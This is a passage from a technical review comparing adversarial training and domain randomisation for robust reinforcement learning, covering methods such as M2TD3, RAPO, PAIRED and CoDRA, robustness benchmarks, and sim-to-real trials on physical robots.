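*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) presents M2TD3, a method that aims for robustness in the strict worst case. M2TD3 is one of the two adversarial methods that Zouitine and colleagues later combined with a limit on how fast settings can change.

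The adversary in M2TD3 is only a list of settings, ω. The critic receives these settings as an extra input, so its estimate Q(s, a, ω) shows how the return would change if, say, the torso were slightly heavier. With θ for the weights of the policy, each update moves the policy up the slope of the critic's estimate and the settings down it:

θ ← θ + λ · ∂Q/∂θ

ω ← ω − λ′ · ∂Q/∂ω

Here λ and λ′ are step sizes. A single ω could get stuck at the heaviest torso even when a light torso gave a lower return. The program therefore keeps five candidate values of ω, moves only the worst, and replaces any that is too close to another or is rarely the worst. On InvertedPendulum with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors are around 100, so using several candidates probably helps.

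Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks, each with one to three uncertain settings. They trained ten agents per method on each task and tested them on every combination of ten values per setting. The table covers five of the tasks.

| Task | M2TD3, worst | Randomisation, worst | M2TD3, average | Randomisation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two settings | 4130 | 1640 | 5440 | 6320 |
| InvertedPendulum, one setting | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
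| Walker, one setting | 2830 | 2190 | 3700 | 3590 |
| HalfCheetah, one setting | 3140 | 3190 | 3890 | 5930 |
| HalfCheetah, one setting, narrower range | 5270 | 6760 | 6000 | 8110 |

M2TD3 had the better worst-case return in 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomisation had the better average return in 13. On the two tasks with a narrow range, randomisation did better on both measures. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns hardly vary across the range, a good average is enough to ensure a good worst case, and the harder max-min optimisation only produces a less well-trained policy.

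They also adapted RARL so that its adversary chose settings instead of forces. On several tasks the resulting agents could barely move. Part of the reason is that this version used an older learning algorithm, DDPG, but M2TD3's method did better on all 19 tasks even with DDPG. Tanabe and colleagues blame RARL's alternation between the two players. Suppose the agent chooses x and the adversary y, and the return is

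y² − x² + 3xy

The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The agent's best reply to any y is x = 1.5y, and the adversary's best reply to any x is y = −1.5x. If the players take turns making their best reply, each full round multiplies both numbers by −2.25, moving them further from the equilibrium. If both players instead take small steps at the same time, they converge to the equilibrium in this example.

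M2TD3 assumes that the settings stay fixed throughout an episode. Another method, M3DDPG, assumes that the settings can change to the worst ones at every step, which is the kind of excessive caution that Zouitine and colleagues warn about. When both methods used the same learning algorithm, M3DDPG had a lower worst-case return than M2TD3 on 17 of the 19 tasks.

### Reweighting simulators and outcomes

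The methods so far concentrate on bad settings without limiting how far the training can move away from the settings the designer thinks likely. RAPO, which Kim and Sreenath (2026) present in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, sets such a limit. It begins with a collection of simulators, each with its own mass, friction and so on. Simulator k starts with a weight ρₖ and gets a score hₖ, the average value that the critic gives to the states the agent would reach next in it. The new weight wₖ is proportional to

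ρₖ · exp(−β hₖ)

so simulators with low scores gain weight. The program raises β until the weights have moved by a fixed budget κ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

w₁ log(w₁/ρ₁) + w₂ log(w₂/ρ₂) + … = κ

Suppose normal and slippery ground start with equal weights. With a budget of 0.19, the adversary can raise the weight of slippery ground to 80%. The fast gait then scores 36 and the careful gait 64. With a budget of 0.69, the adversary could put all the weight on slippery ground, which is the strict worst case.

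The second part of RAPO does the same for the outcomes of a single action. For each state and action, the program collects possible next states s′ from the simulators and replaces their average value with

−(1/η) · log( average of exp(−ηV(s′)) ) − ε/η

Here V(s′) is the critic's value for s′, ε is another budget, and the temperature η determines how much extra weight the bad outcomes get. If two equally likely next states are worth 100 and 20, a budget of 0.19 lowers their average value from 60 to about 36. Finding the right η at every step would be slow, so a network called AdvNet learns to predict it. The algorithm runs its episodes in the ordinary simulator and makes the values that the agent learns from more pessimistic, although Kim and Sreenath describe this as steering trajectories towards low returns.

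Kim and Sreenath tested Walker2D with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque scaled one at a time by factors of 0.5 to 1.5. The training range was 0.8 to 1.2. Outside that range, RAPO kept a higher return than PPO alone, PPO with domain randomisation, RARL and EPOpt, with five runs per method. Removing either part of RAPO made the agents less robust, and removing both, which leaves uniform randomisation, made them the least robust. The paper gives these results as plots.

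It gives figures for a simulated four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) that has to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The altered test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and disturbances up to twice as strong.

| Method | Tracking error, training range | Tracking error, altered | Crashes, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
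| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Under altered conditions, RAPO's tracking error is 36% lower than domain randomisation's. In the training range, it is almost as low as PPO's. The errors leave out flights that crashed, which probably makes the other methods look better than they are. The crash rates are weaker evidence. The paper reports rates of 12% and 16% from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can only give multiples of 5%, so the count or the percentages must be wrong. If there were 20 flights, a drone that crashes 12% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing them all.

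RARL and EPOpt did not clearly improve on domain randomisation here. EPOpt tracked the path slightly better but crashed more often, and RARL did worse on both measures. An adversary or a worst-case rule is therefore not enough by itself to outperform randomly drawn settings.

### Impossible environments and regret

Any search for bad settings goes wrong if the range includes some in which no policy can succeed. Mehta and colleagues at first let the lander's engine strength go as low as 6, but below about 8 the lander nearly always hits the ground too fast. Uniform sampling would have drawn those strengths in one episode in seven. The learned sampler drew them far more often, and the agent learned nothing useful. This imbalance revealed the mistake, and the researchers raised the lower limit. Plain randomisation doesn't reveal such mistakes, as Vinitsky and colleagues' failed friction range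 for HalfCheetah showed.

An adversary rewarded for a low return has an even stronger incentive to do this, because an impossible task is the most reliable way to lower the return. Suppose the walker with two gaits may also have to cross deep mud, where either gait earns 5, the highest return possible there.

| | Normal ground | Slippery ground | Deep mud | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
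| Fast gait | 100 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Careful gait | 80 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The adversary always chooses mud, and the worst-case return no longer distinguishes the gaits. Regret still distinguishes them because it compares the agent's return with the best possible return on the same ground. Both gaits have zero regret in mud, so an adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by choosing it. The careful gait is still better by this measure, because its largest regret is 20 and the other gait's is 40.

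In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose success earns a reward of 80 to 100, failure earns 0 to 10, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 20, while any policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 70, so minimising the largest regret rules out every avoidable failure. The proof requires that the gap between success and failure be wider than the spread within each, and that one policy can succeed in every solvable environment.

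Judging policies by regret also has a weakness, because only each policy's largest regret counts. If every policy lost at least 50 on some other ground, a loss of 40 on slippery ground would count as no worse than a loss of 20.

### PAIRED

To calculate regret, one needs the best attainable return, which is usually unknown for a new environment. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist, much as Huang and colleagues later used an oracle. Their method is called PAIRED, and each round has four steps:

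1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the agent learns to reduce it.

An unsolvable environment gives the adversary no reward, because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest environment that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't. As the agent improves, the adversary has to build harder environments, so the difficulty should rise gradually. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent minimises its largest regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best reply to the agent. Before then, the accuracy of the regret estimate is limited by how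 well the antagonist performs.

The main experiment used mazes in which the agent saw only the squares near it. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and the obstacles one by one. The researchers compared PAIRED with random placement and with an adversary that minimised the agent's return. They then tested the agents in hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

Agents trained with each method coped with changes in the number of obstacles, though those trained against the return-minimising adversary did noticeably worse with 50 obstacles. Results differed more in the harder mazes. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-minimising adversary and none for those trained with random placement. In Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did. Random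 placement rarely produces long corridors, so agents trained that way get little practice at following them.

Dennis and colleagues also tested agents under changed physics. On Hopper, an adversary applied forces at the joints, and its strength rose from a tenth of the agent's to match it over 300 rounds. With the return-minimising adversary at full strength, the agent's return fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable, and agents trained with PAIRED were more robust on a grid of masses and frictions. But researchers who use return-minimising adversaries normally cap their strength well below the agent's. The experiment therefore shows that PAIRED needs less tuning, but doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned return-minimising adversary. The experiment also didn't include domain randomisation.

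### Repairing PAIRED

In practice, PAIRED often performs worse than its theory suggests. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found two main reasons. First, the adversary makes more than 169 choices to build a maze before it gets any reward, so it has difficulty learning which choices mattered. Second, it tends to settle on a narrow set of designs, and in one experiment its mazes became emptier as training went on.

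The other problem is that the agent can fall permanently behind the antagonist. In a car-racing game, the adversary found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the agent couldn't. The tracks then became simpler, but the agent still didn't learn to drive them, so the regret stayed high and the adversary had no incentive to change. After five million steps, the agent couldn't drive a plain round track.

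The researchers tried two remedies. An entropy bonus rewards the adversary and both agents for varying their choices. Imitation adds a term that pulls the agent's policy towards the antagonist's, since the antagonist already knows how to solve the task. They trained agents on mazes with 25 obstacles and tested them in twelve unseen mazes, with five training runs per method:

| Method | Average share of attempts solved |
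|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

The repairs more than doubled PAIRED's success rate, but Robust PLR did at least as well without a learned adversary. Robust PLR generates mazes at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and trains the agent on those with the highest estimates. Much of an adversary's benefit may therefore come from selecting useful environments, which a simple rule can also do, as in EPOpt.

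On real Formula 1 tracks that the agents had never seen, PAIRED with an entropy bonus and imitation in both directions beat Robust PLR by a clear margin over ten runs. Mediratta and colleagues report this result, and the comparison with domain randomisation, as a plot. The best remedy depended on the task. In the mazes with 25 obstacles, PAIRED worked better when only the agent imitated the antagonist. When the number of obstacles varied from 0 to 60, the entropy bonus worked best without any imitation. A designer would have to find the best remedy by testing, which makes a method meant to choose environments automatically somewhat less appealing.

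### Changes that the designer did not name

An adversary that sets the physics directly can combine a heavy torso with a slippery floor, or add a delay or a stiff hinge, but it can change only the settings that the designer thought to include.

Most of the tests above change only quantities that the designer chose to vary in training. M2TD3's results come from the same ranges it trained on, where it should do well if the training works. The sliding puck and RAPO's drone faced values of these quantities outside their training ranges.

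In one experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept Hopper's torso mass at 6 throughout training and varied only friction, damping and joint inertia. The agent still coped with a broad range of other masses, though not as broad as when mass had varied too. Some robustness therefore carries over to a change that the designer left out. The paper shows this only as a plot for a single robot, and compares these agents with agents trained in one fixed environment. Uniform randomisation over the same three quantities might have done as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

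A designer who can collect some data from the real environment can also correct a bad range. Rajeswaran and colleagues started with masses and frictions far from those of a simulated target. After each episode in the target, they gave more weight to the settings that best explained the recorded movements and retrained the agent. Hopper could hop without falling after five such episodes and had a good policy after eleven. An agent learning from scratch in the target would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to do as well. This procedure corrects the values of mass and friction, but it can't add a quantity missing from the designer's list.

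## Benchmarks and direct comparisons across methods

Most of the experiments so far come from researchers testing a method they had just invented, and many leave out domain randomisation. A benchmark runs many existing methods on the same altered environments. The three relevant benchmarks are RRLS, Robust Gymnasium and RobustRLlib. Schott and colleagues describe the first two as young, with limited adoption. RobustRLlib is newer still and includes the most methods.

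### RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues built a library of 17 robust methods, including RARL, domain randomisation and ATLA, which trains the agent against an adversary that falsifies its observations. Some of the methods learn only from recordings. For those that learn by acting, the main test has six tasks: three running tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), reaching with a robot arm, steering through a maze, and racing a car.

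The researchers trained five agents per method on each task, froze them, and ran each for 20 episodes in every altered condition. The 110 conditions for these methods each changed one thing, such as gravity, motor strength or road friction. For the three running robots, the changes came in four levels, from 10% to 40% above or below the standard value. The researchers converted returns to a score, which for the running robots is 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert one.

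On average, robust methods beat ordinary ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest. These averages include methods that learn from recordings, and they mix methods built on strong and weak base algorithms, so Chen and colleagues also compare each method with the algorithm it extends. By that measure, RARL and domain randomisation together gained 6.6 points (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). The methods that learn by acting but don't change the physics, such as ATLA, gained 5.5 points (2.8 to 8.3). The paper doesn't split the 6.6 points between RARL and domain randomisation, and it shows each method's score, including any loss in the unchanged environment, only in plots.

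In a separate test on Hopper, domain randomisation performed best when the dynamics changed, for example through weaker motors or shoves to the torso, and when there were delays in execution. A version of ATLA performed best when noise or an attack disturbed the observations or actions, and RARL did not perform best on any of these types of shift.

The randomised agents had never trained with delays. Their training varied only gravity, body shape and motor strength, each by at most 10%. Given their result with delays, domain randomisation, too, may carry over to changes that the designer didn't specify.

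But the randomised agents used SAC as their base algorithm, while the RARL agents used PPO or TRPO. Chen and colleagues find that algorithms like SAC, which reuse old experience, generally scored higher on the running robots than algorithms like PPO. SAC's entropy bonus can also make an agent more robust. The randomised agents' lead over RARL may therefore come from SAC rather than from randomisation.

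ATLA's lead may have other explanations. Its agents trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for RARL and one million for domain randomisation. The version that led also remembers the last 100 steps, so it can work out what has changed and adapt. Chen and colleagues call it their strongest method among those that learn by acting, but it lost more than half its score on Hopper when changed physics, noisy motors and delays were combined.

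RobustRLlib compares methods in two harder simulations, a walking humanoid and an arm that opens a drawer. All the methods extend PPO and get the same number of training interactions. They include domain randomisation and ATLA, whose agents also train with randomised physics, but not RARL. The researchers tested the arm on masses, frictions and delays beyond the training ranges. The domain randomisation agents opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the limit on joint strain every time. SPiDR also randomises the physics, and it adds a penalty where the randomised simulators predict different next states. Its agents opened the drawer equally often and kept within the strain limit in 84% of episodes.

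### One set of agents, two rankings

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of unequal base algorithms by building every method on TD3, a successor to DDPG that has no entropy bonus. It trains ten agents for each combination of method and robot for five million steps, then tests them on a grid of fixed combinations of three physical settings, such as friction and the masses of two body parts.

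RRLS's averages over all robots match those in the fixed-settings test of *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, by the same group, to the second decimal place. The two papers seem to report the same experiment, so RRLS doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. But it gives the scores for each robot and adds NR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues' method of mixing the agent's and the adversary's actions. Scores are again scaled so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

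| Robot | Randomisation, worst | RARL, worst | NR-MDP, worst | Randomisation, average | RARL, average | NR-MDP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | −0.25 | 1.65 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 2.31 | −1.30 | −0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 2.08 | −0.99 | −0.85 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 | 0.44 | −2.22 | 1.15 | 0.47 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 1.22 | −0.35 | −1.08 |
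| All five | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.58 | 1.68 | −0.30 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation has the highest average return on all five robots, but M2TD3 has the highest worst-case return on four of them, with randomisation slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. On Ant, randomisation ranks third by worst-case return, behind M2TD3 and RARL. RARL has a higher worst-case return than ordinary training on every robot, but a lower average return on three of the five.

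Whether RARL or randomisation does better in the worst case depends on the robot. According to the paper's text, RARL did better on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but in its table randomisation did better on all three. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations over the ten runs, randomisation's lead on HalfCheetah and Walker is too large to be chance, and so is RARL's lead on Ant. The differences on Hopper and HumanoidStandup could easily be chance.

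The scoring also gives the noisiest robot too much weight. It measures every result in units of M2TD3's improvement over ordinary training. On HumanoidStandup that improvement is small compared with the spread between runs (1.0 ± 3.3), so random differences can produce large scores. NR-MDP's worst-case score there is −2.22, and leaving HumanoidStandup out raises its overall worst-case score from −0.58 to −0.18. It also widens randomisation's lead over RARL, as randomisation's score rises from 0.52 to 0.64 and RARL's falls from 0.33 to 0.30.

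NR-MDP is the most relevant method in the table for the question of transfer, because its adversary could interfere only with the agent's actions. These disturbances had to substitute for changes in mass and friction during training. In this experiment, the adversaries in RARL and M2TD3 chose the physical settings directly, from the same ranges as the test, and domain randomisation also drew from those ranges. NR-MDP's agents did worse than ordinarily trained agents in the worst case on all five robots, and worse on average on four of them.

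On HalfCheetah, these agents earned about 11,000 against their own adversary, while RARL's agents earned about −70 against theirs. Zouitine and colleagues warn that the two returns are not comparable, because the adversaries had different powers. But RARL's agents had the better worst-case return under changed physics, which shows again that an agent's return against its own adversary is weak evidence of how it will perform when the physics changes.

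The test also used extreme changes. One of Ant's front legs could weigh up to 75 times its standard weight, and the other up to 50 times. Hopper's torso was always lighter than standard, at 3% to 85% of the usual weight. In the cart example, an adversary that mixes its actions with the agent's can't imitate a lighter cart at full force, and the same limit may apply to Hopper's lighter torso. NR-MDP's failure is therefore weak evidence about how it handles small changes, such as a torso 10% heavier than expected.

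### Robust Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, along with ways to disturb their observations, rewards, actions and physics. Its experiments include neither RARL nor domain randomisation, so they can't be used to compare the two. It also distinguishes two kinds of test that other papers sometimes confuse: post-training tests, where the disturbance appears only after training has ended, and in-training tests, where the agent trains and is scored under the same kind of disturbance.

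Only a post-training test, which introduces a disturbance after training ends, can show that robustness extends to disturbances the agent hasn't seen. In Gu and colleagues' tests of PPO on HalfCheetah with random noise, returns fell fastest when the noise was absent from training. But their tests of robust methods all included the disturbance during training. One of these tests included ATLA and used two tasks in which a robot arm opens a door or lifts an object. Features of the scene, such as the door's distance and the height of its handle, changed together. ATLA was less robust than RSC, a method that rewrites the training data to break such coincidental links. Training against an adversary that makes small changes to the observations doesn't teach the agent which features are linked only by coincidence.

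### Pushes and masses

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares methods on only two simulated machines, a cart that balances one pole and a cart that balances two poles joined end to end. This makes it easier to see why one method wins than in a benchmark with dozens of conditions. Lee and Lee trained 20 agents with each method, keeping the learning algorithm (DDPG), network size and number of training steps the same. The benchmark is not neutral, because the paper introduces one of the methods, CoDRA, but it includes domain randomisation and tests every agent under both steady pushes and altered masses.

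CoDRA is meant to stop the adversary from simply pushing as hard as it can. Write c₁, c₂, … for the costs at successive steps, which grow as the pole tilts or the cart drifts, and w₁, w₂, … for the adversary's forces. The agent tries to lower, and the adversary to raise, the ratio

(c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …) / (w₁² + γw₂² + γ²w₃² + …)

In H-infinity control, κ² is an upper bound on a similar ratio for every possible disturbance. Lee and Lee measure their ratio only for the adversary they train, so they do not claim that the bound holds for all disturbances.

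Suppose a force of 1 leads to a cost of 2, so the ratio of cost to squared force is 2. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator. If the pole only tilts further and the cost rises to 6, the ratio drops to 1.5, so the adversary does worse. If the pole falls and the cost rises to 12, the ratio rises to 3. Doubling the force again can't make the pole fall any further, so the cost stays at 12 and the ratio drops to 0.75. Of these three forces, the adversary therefore does best with the weakest one that topples the pole, whereas RARL's adversary has no incentive to limit its force.

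As written, the ratio would also reward an adversary for applying almost no force, because dividing a small cost by a number near zero gives a very large result. In the actual updates, the program scales each term by its estimated total plus 1, so the incentive to reduce the force to zero weakens as the force gets small. The ratio doesn't change the direction of the agent's own update, so any benefit must come from the different forces the agent meets in training.

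The agents faced no adversary in either of the two tests. One test applied a constant sideways force of up to 6 to the pole, while the adversary had been limited to 2.5 on the single pole. The other changed the masses of the pole and cart and applied no force. The randomised agents had trained on mass ranges that covered this whole test. The table gives average costs for the single pole, so lower is better.

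| Method | Unchanged | Push of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

The ranking changes between the two tests. Domain randomisation performed best under altered masses and worst under a strong push. RARL performed best under the push but worse than ordinary training under altered masses. Each method did best on the kind of change it had practised. However, RARL performed almost the same as ordinary training under the push, so its adversary seems to have added nothing on this machine.

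Results varied widely between runs, even with 20 agents. RARL's cost under the push had a standard deviation of 19. Lee and Lee don't report the spread for randomised agents in that test, but if it was similar, the randomised agents' 25-point disadvantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The 10-point advantage under altered masses could be due to chance.

CoDRA did much better on the double pole than on the single one. Under a push of 4, its average cost was 2.6, compared with 5.1 for RARL, the best of the other methods. The pole fell in 8% of its episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of the nine combinations of masses, though it had never trained with altered masses. The exception was a light lower pole under a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.2, compared with 1.7 for a method in which the adversary occasionally takes over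 the controls.

Under altered masses, CoDRA's best rival was training with random pushes. For eight of the nine mass combinations, it beat all the other rivals, including domain randomisation, whose agents had trained on those same masses. Its average cost over all nine was 1.28, compared with 0.89 for CoDRA, a difference that chance could explain. Under steady pushes, CoDRA's lead over training with random pushes was too large for chance to explain. So on this machine, training against pushes also helped with altered masses, but a learned adversary wasn't clearly needed for that. On the single pole, however, training with random pushes gave the worst result of all under altered masses.

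After only 100,000 training steps, ordinary agents still had a cost about 30 times CoDRA's on the unchanged double pole, so they had probably not learned the task properly. Part of CoDRA's lead may therefore reflect faster learning, and longer training might reduce it.

### What a fair comparison needs

The number of training steps affects how methods rank, but it isn't obvious whether to count the adversary's steps. In Lee and Lee's version of RARL, the agent and the adversary took turns learning for ten episodes each. Every method had 100,000 steps, but RARL's agent learned during only about half of the episodes. In the humanoid simulation in RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues gave ordinary PPO 1,500 rounds of training, and gave ATLA's agent and adversary 750 each. This is fair if simulation is the main limit on training. But if the agent trained against an adversary does worse, we can't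 tell whether the adversary didn't help or the agent had too little training. Researchers could find out by also reporting results with equal steps for the agent.

Comparisons also depend on when training stops. In RRLS, ordinary and randomised agents quickly learned to walk on Walker. M2TD3 had overtaken them by five million steps, while RARL stabilised only towards the end. A comparison at one million steps would have made both adversarial methods look worse. Computing time per step also differs between methods. In Chen and colleagues' setup, two million steps of PPO on Walker2D took 0.8 hours, while one million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours.

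Adversarial methods are harder to tune as thoroughly as other methods because they have more settings. For RARL with PPO, Chen and colleagues used a force of 5 newtons on the running robots and 10 in the maze. In the maze and on the race track, they also trained the agent twice as often as the adversary, delayed the adversary's start and switched it off a quarter of the time. Domain randomisation mainly needs a list of quantities to vary and a range for each, though a bad range can ruin it, as it did for HalfCheetah in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments. A fair study would try the same number of configurations for every method and choose among them without using results from the changed test environments.

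The test should favour neither method. In Lee and Lee's experiment, the pushes resembled RARL's training, and the altered masses were exactly what the randomised agents had trained on. A change new to both, such as a delay or a stiffer hinge, would have tested transfer better. RobustRLlib tests delays, but it uses SAC for one method and PPO or TRPO for the other. None of these studies compares RARL with domain randomisation using the same base algorithm and a change that neither method trained on.

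Most of the studies also have too few runs to detect moderate differences. With five agents per method, as in RobustRLlib, the true difference must be about two standard deviations for a standard test to detect it 80% of the time. That threshold falls to about 1.3 standard deviations with the ten agents in RRLS and about 0.9 with the 20 in Lee and Lee. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's advantage over ordinary training was about a third of a standard deviation, which would take well over 100 agents per method to detect.

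For measuring the effect of a shift, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, recommend a method from economics called difference-in-differences. The researchers run a trained agent for some episodes, introduce the shift, and keep going. They also run the same agent without the shift. The impact is

(return after − return before, with the shift) − (return after − return before, without it)

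In a simulator, a run with the shift and a run without it can use the same random numbers. The two runs are then identical until the shift begins, so any later difference must come from the shift. This isolates the effect of the shift much better than comparing a robot's performance on two different days.

The protocol ranks methods by cumulative impact, which can favour a bad agent, so impact is useful only alongside the returns. Under the push of 6 on the single pole, NR-MDP's cost rose by 26.5 and RARL's by 27.9. NR-MDP therefore ranks higher by impact, although its cost was higher than RARL's both with and without the push. The walker that stands still and earns 10 on any surface would have an impact of zero and rank above nearly every agent that walks.

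Fujimoto and colleagues also warn that an average over a whole test can hide a decline. In their example, three agents have the same average return over a test in which the shift steadily worsens, but one agent's return stays level while another's starts highest and ends lowest. Separate results for each level of shift would show the decline, as they did for the shrinking lead of robust methods in RobustRLlib.

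A worst-case score is biased downward because it is the lowest of many averages, some of which are low by chance. In RRLS, each average comes from only five episodes per agent, so an agent with erratic returns can get a poor worst-case score even if no setting is especially hard for it. Rerunning the apparently worst setting with new episodes and reporting that result would remove the bias.

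## Evidence from physical robots

Trials on physical robots are an independent check on the simulated results, because researchers don't choose how a real robot differs from its simulator. In the simulation experiments, they decided how the test environment would differ from training, and their choice sometimes favoured one method. There are few hardware trials because robots are slow and break easily.

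### Parts of the reality gap

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap into four parts:

- **Dynamics.** Apart from wrong values for mass and friction, most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, whereas real limbs bend and vibrate under load.
- **Actuation.** Simulated motors usually produce the commanded force at once. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and the manufacturer's software may filter commands in ways the researchers can't see.
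- **Perception.** Simulators often add the same simple random noise to every reading. Real sensor errors can persist from one moment to the next and depend on movement, temperature and lighting.
- **System design.** Messages between a real robot's computers can arrive late or get lost, and safety mechanisms may override the policy.

The review also lists domain randomisation as able to reduce all of the parts, and adversarial training as able to reduce the first three. It classifies the methods without measuring them against each other. For adversarial training, Aljalbout and colleagues cite only RARL, which its inventors tested in simulation. Adversarial training isn't strictly limited to the first three parts, since an adversary can also delay commands, as Huang and colleagues' did in LunarLander. An adversary that only pushes on the body, however, gives the agent no practice with a faulty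 sensor.

### Domain randomisation on hardware

Domain randomisation has the longer record on real robots. In 2018, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a puck under randomised physics, and the policy also worked on a real arm. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation with objects of random size, mass and friction. The skills transferred to the physical hand.

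OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomisation in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The designer still lists the quantities to vary, but the program widens their ranges as the agent succeeds. Friction might start at its standard value, then vary by 5%, and vary by 30% only once the agent can handle smaller variations. Like an adversary, this procedure adapts to the agent, but it doesn't search for the agent's weaknesses.

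It is hard to say how much of the success on physical robots is due to randomisation. Aljalbout and colleagues credit randomisation for successes in four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing, but they cite the same projects as examples of system identification, in which researchers measure the real robot and correct the simulator to match.

Xu and Tran compared different amounts of randomisation on their laboratory cart and pole. Keeping the pole upright required no randomisation. A policy trained in one carefully modelled environment worked on the real cart and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees from vertical.

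Swinging the pole up from below was harder. The first policy, also trained without randomisation, switched so violently between forward and reverse that it broke the cart's plastic wheel in about two seconds. Xu and Tran then added a filter to smooth the voltage and trained several new policies. Only one worked on the real cart. Its training had varied three motor properties by up to 5%, with the range widening over the first 100 episodes. Policies trained with no randomisation failed, as did those trained with four properties or all of them varied by up to 10%.

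These failures were hard to predict from simulation. With moderate noise, policies trained without randomisation swung the simulated pole up in all 100 attempts, but on the real cart they got it nowhere near upright. Even the successful policy typically needed 15 to 40 seconds on hardware, compared with about two in simulation. Xu and Tran call their evidence limited, and the successful policy differed from the others in several ways. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that a badly chosen range can ruin domain randomisation.

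Researchers can measure how well a simulator predicts performance on a physical robot by testing many policies in simulation and on the robot, then correlating the scores. If the correlation is near zero, an improvement in simulation is little evidence of an improvement on the robot. None of the adversarial studies below tested enough policies on physical robots to calculate this correlation.

### Why most training includes random pushes

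Current methods for training walking robots usually combine domain randomisation with random pushes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) varies mass, friction, delays and joint-controller settings, and pushes the robot at intervals that shorten to one to three seconds in the strongest version. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) randomises the physics at the start of each episode and applies a random impulse every five seconds.

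Randomised masses and random pushes prepare a robot for different problems. A randomised mass usually stays fixed for an episode, like a real error in the robot's assumed weight, while a push is sudden, like a collision or a stumble. In Lee and Lee's simulations, agents trained with altered masses did worst under a strong push to the single pole, so it makes sense to train with both. Random pushes are also simpler to set up than an adversary.

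A random disturbance can also stand in for errors that the designer can't name. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, start from the robot's equation of motion. They show that changing the simulator's settings has the same effect as keeping the standard physics and adding an extra torque:

torque needed under standard physics = motor torque + τ(s, p)

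Here s stands for the robot's state and p for the settings drawn for the episode. The idea is the same as with the cart's adversary, which used a force to imitate a wrong mass. The simulator's formulas limit which functions τ can represent. If they leave out friction that depends on a gear's position, for example, no choice of p will produce that friction.

Cha and colleagues therefore replace τ with the output of a small neural network. They give the network new random weights at the start of every episode, never train it, and cap the size of the disturbance. Within an episode, the disturbance depends consistently on the robot's state, as a real modelling error would. They report that this made TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid, more robust than existing methods did, in simulation and on the real robot. An adversary's disturbances also depend on the state, so this method would make a good control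 for adversarial training. If untrained networks worked as well as an adversary, the benefit would come from the disturbance's dependence on the state and not from the search for weaknesses.

### Grasping against a second arm

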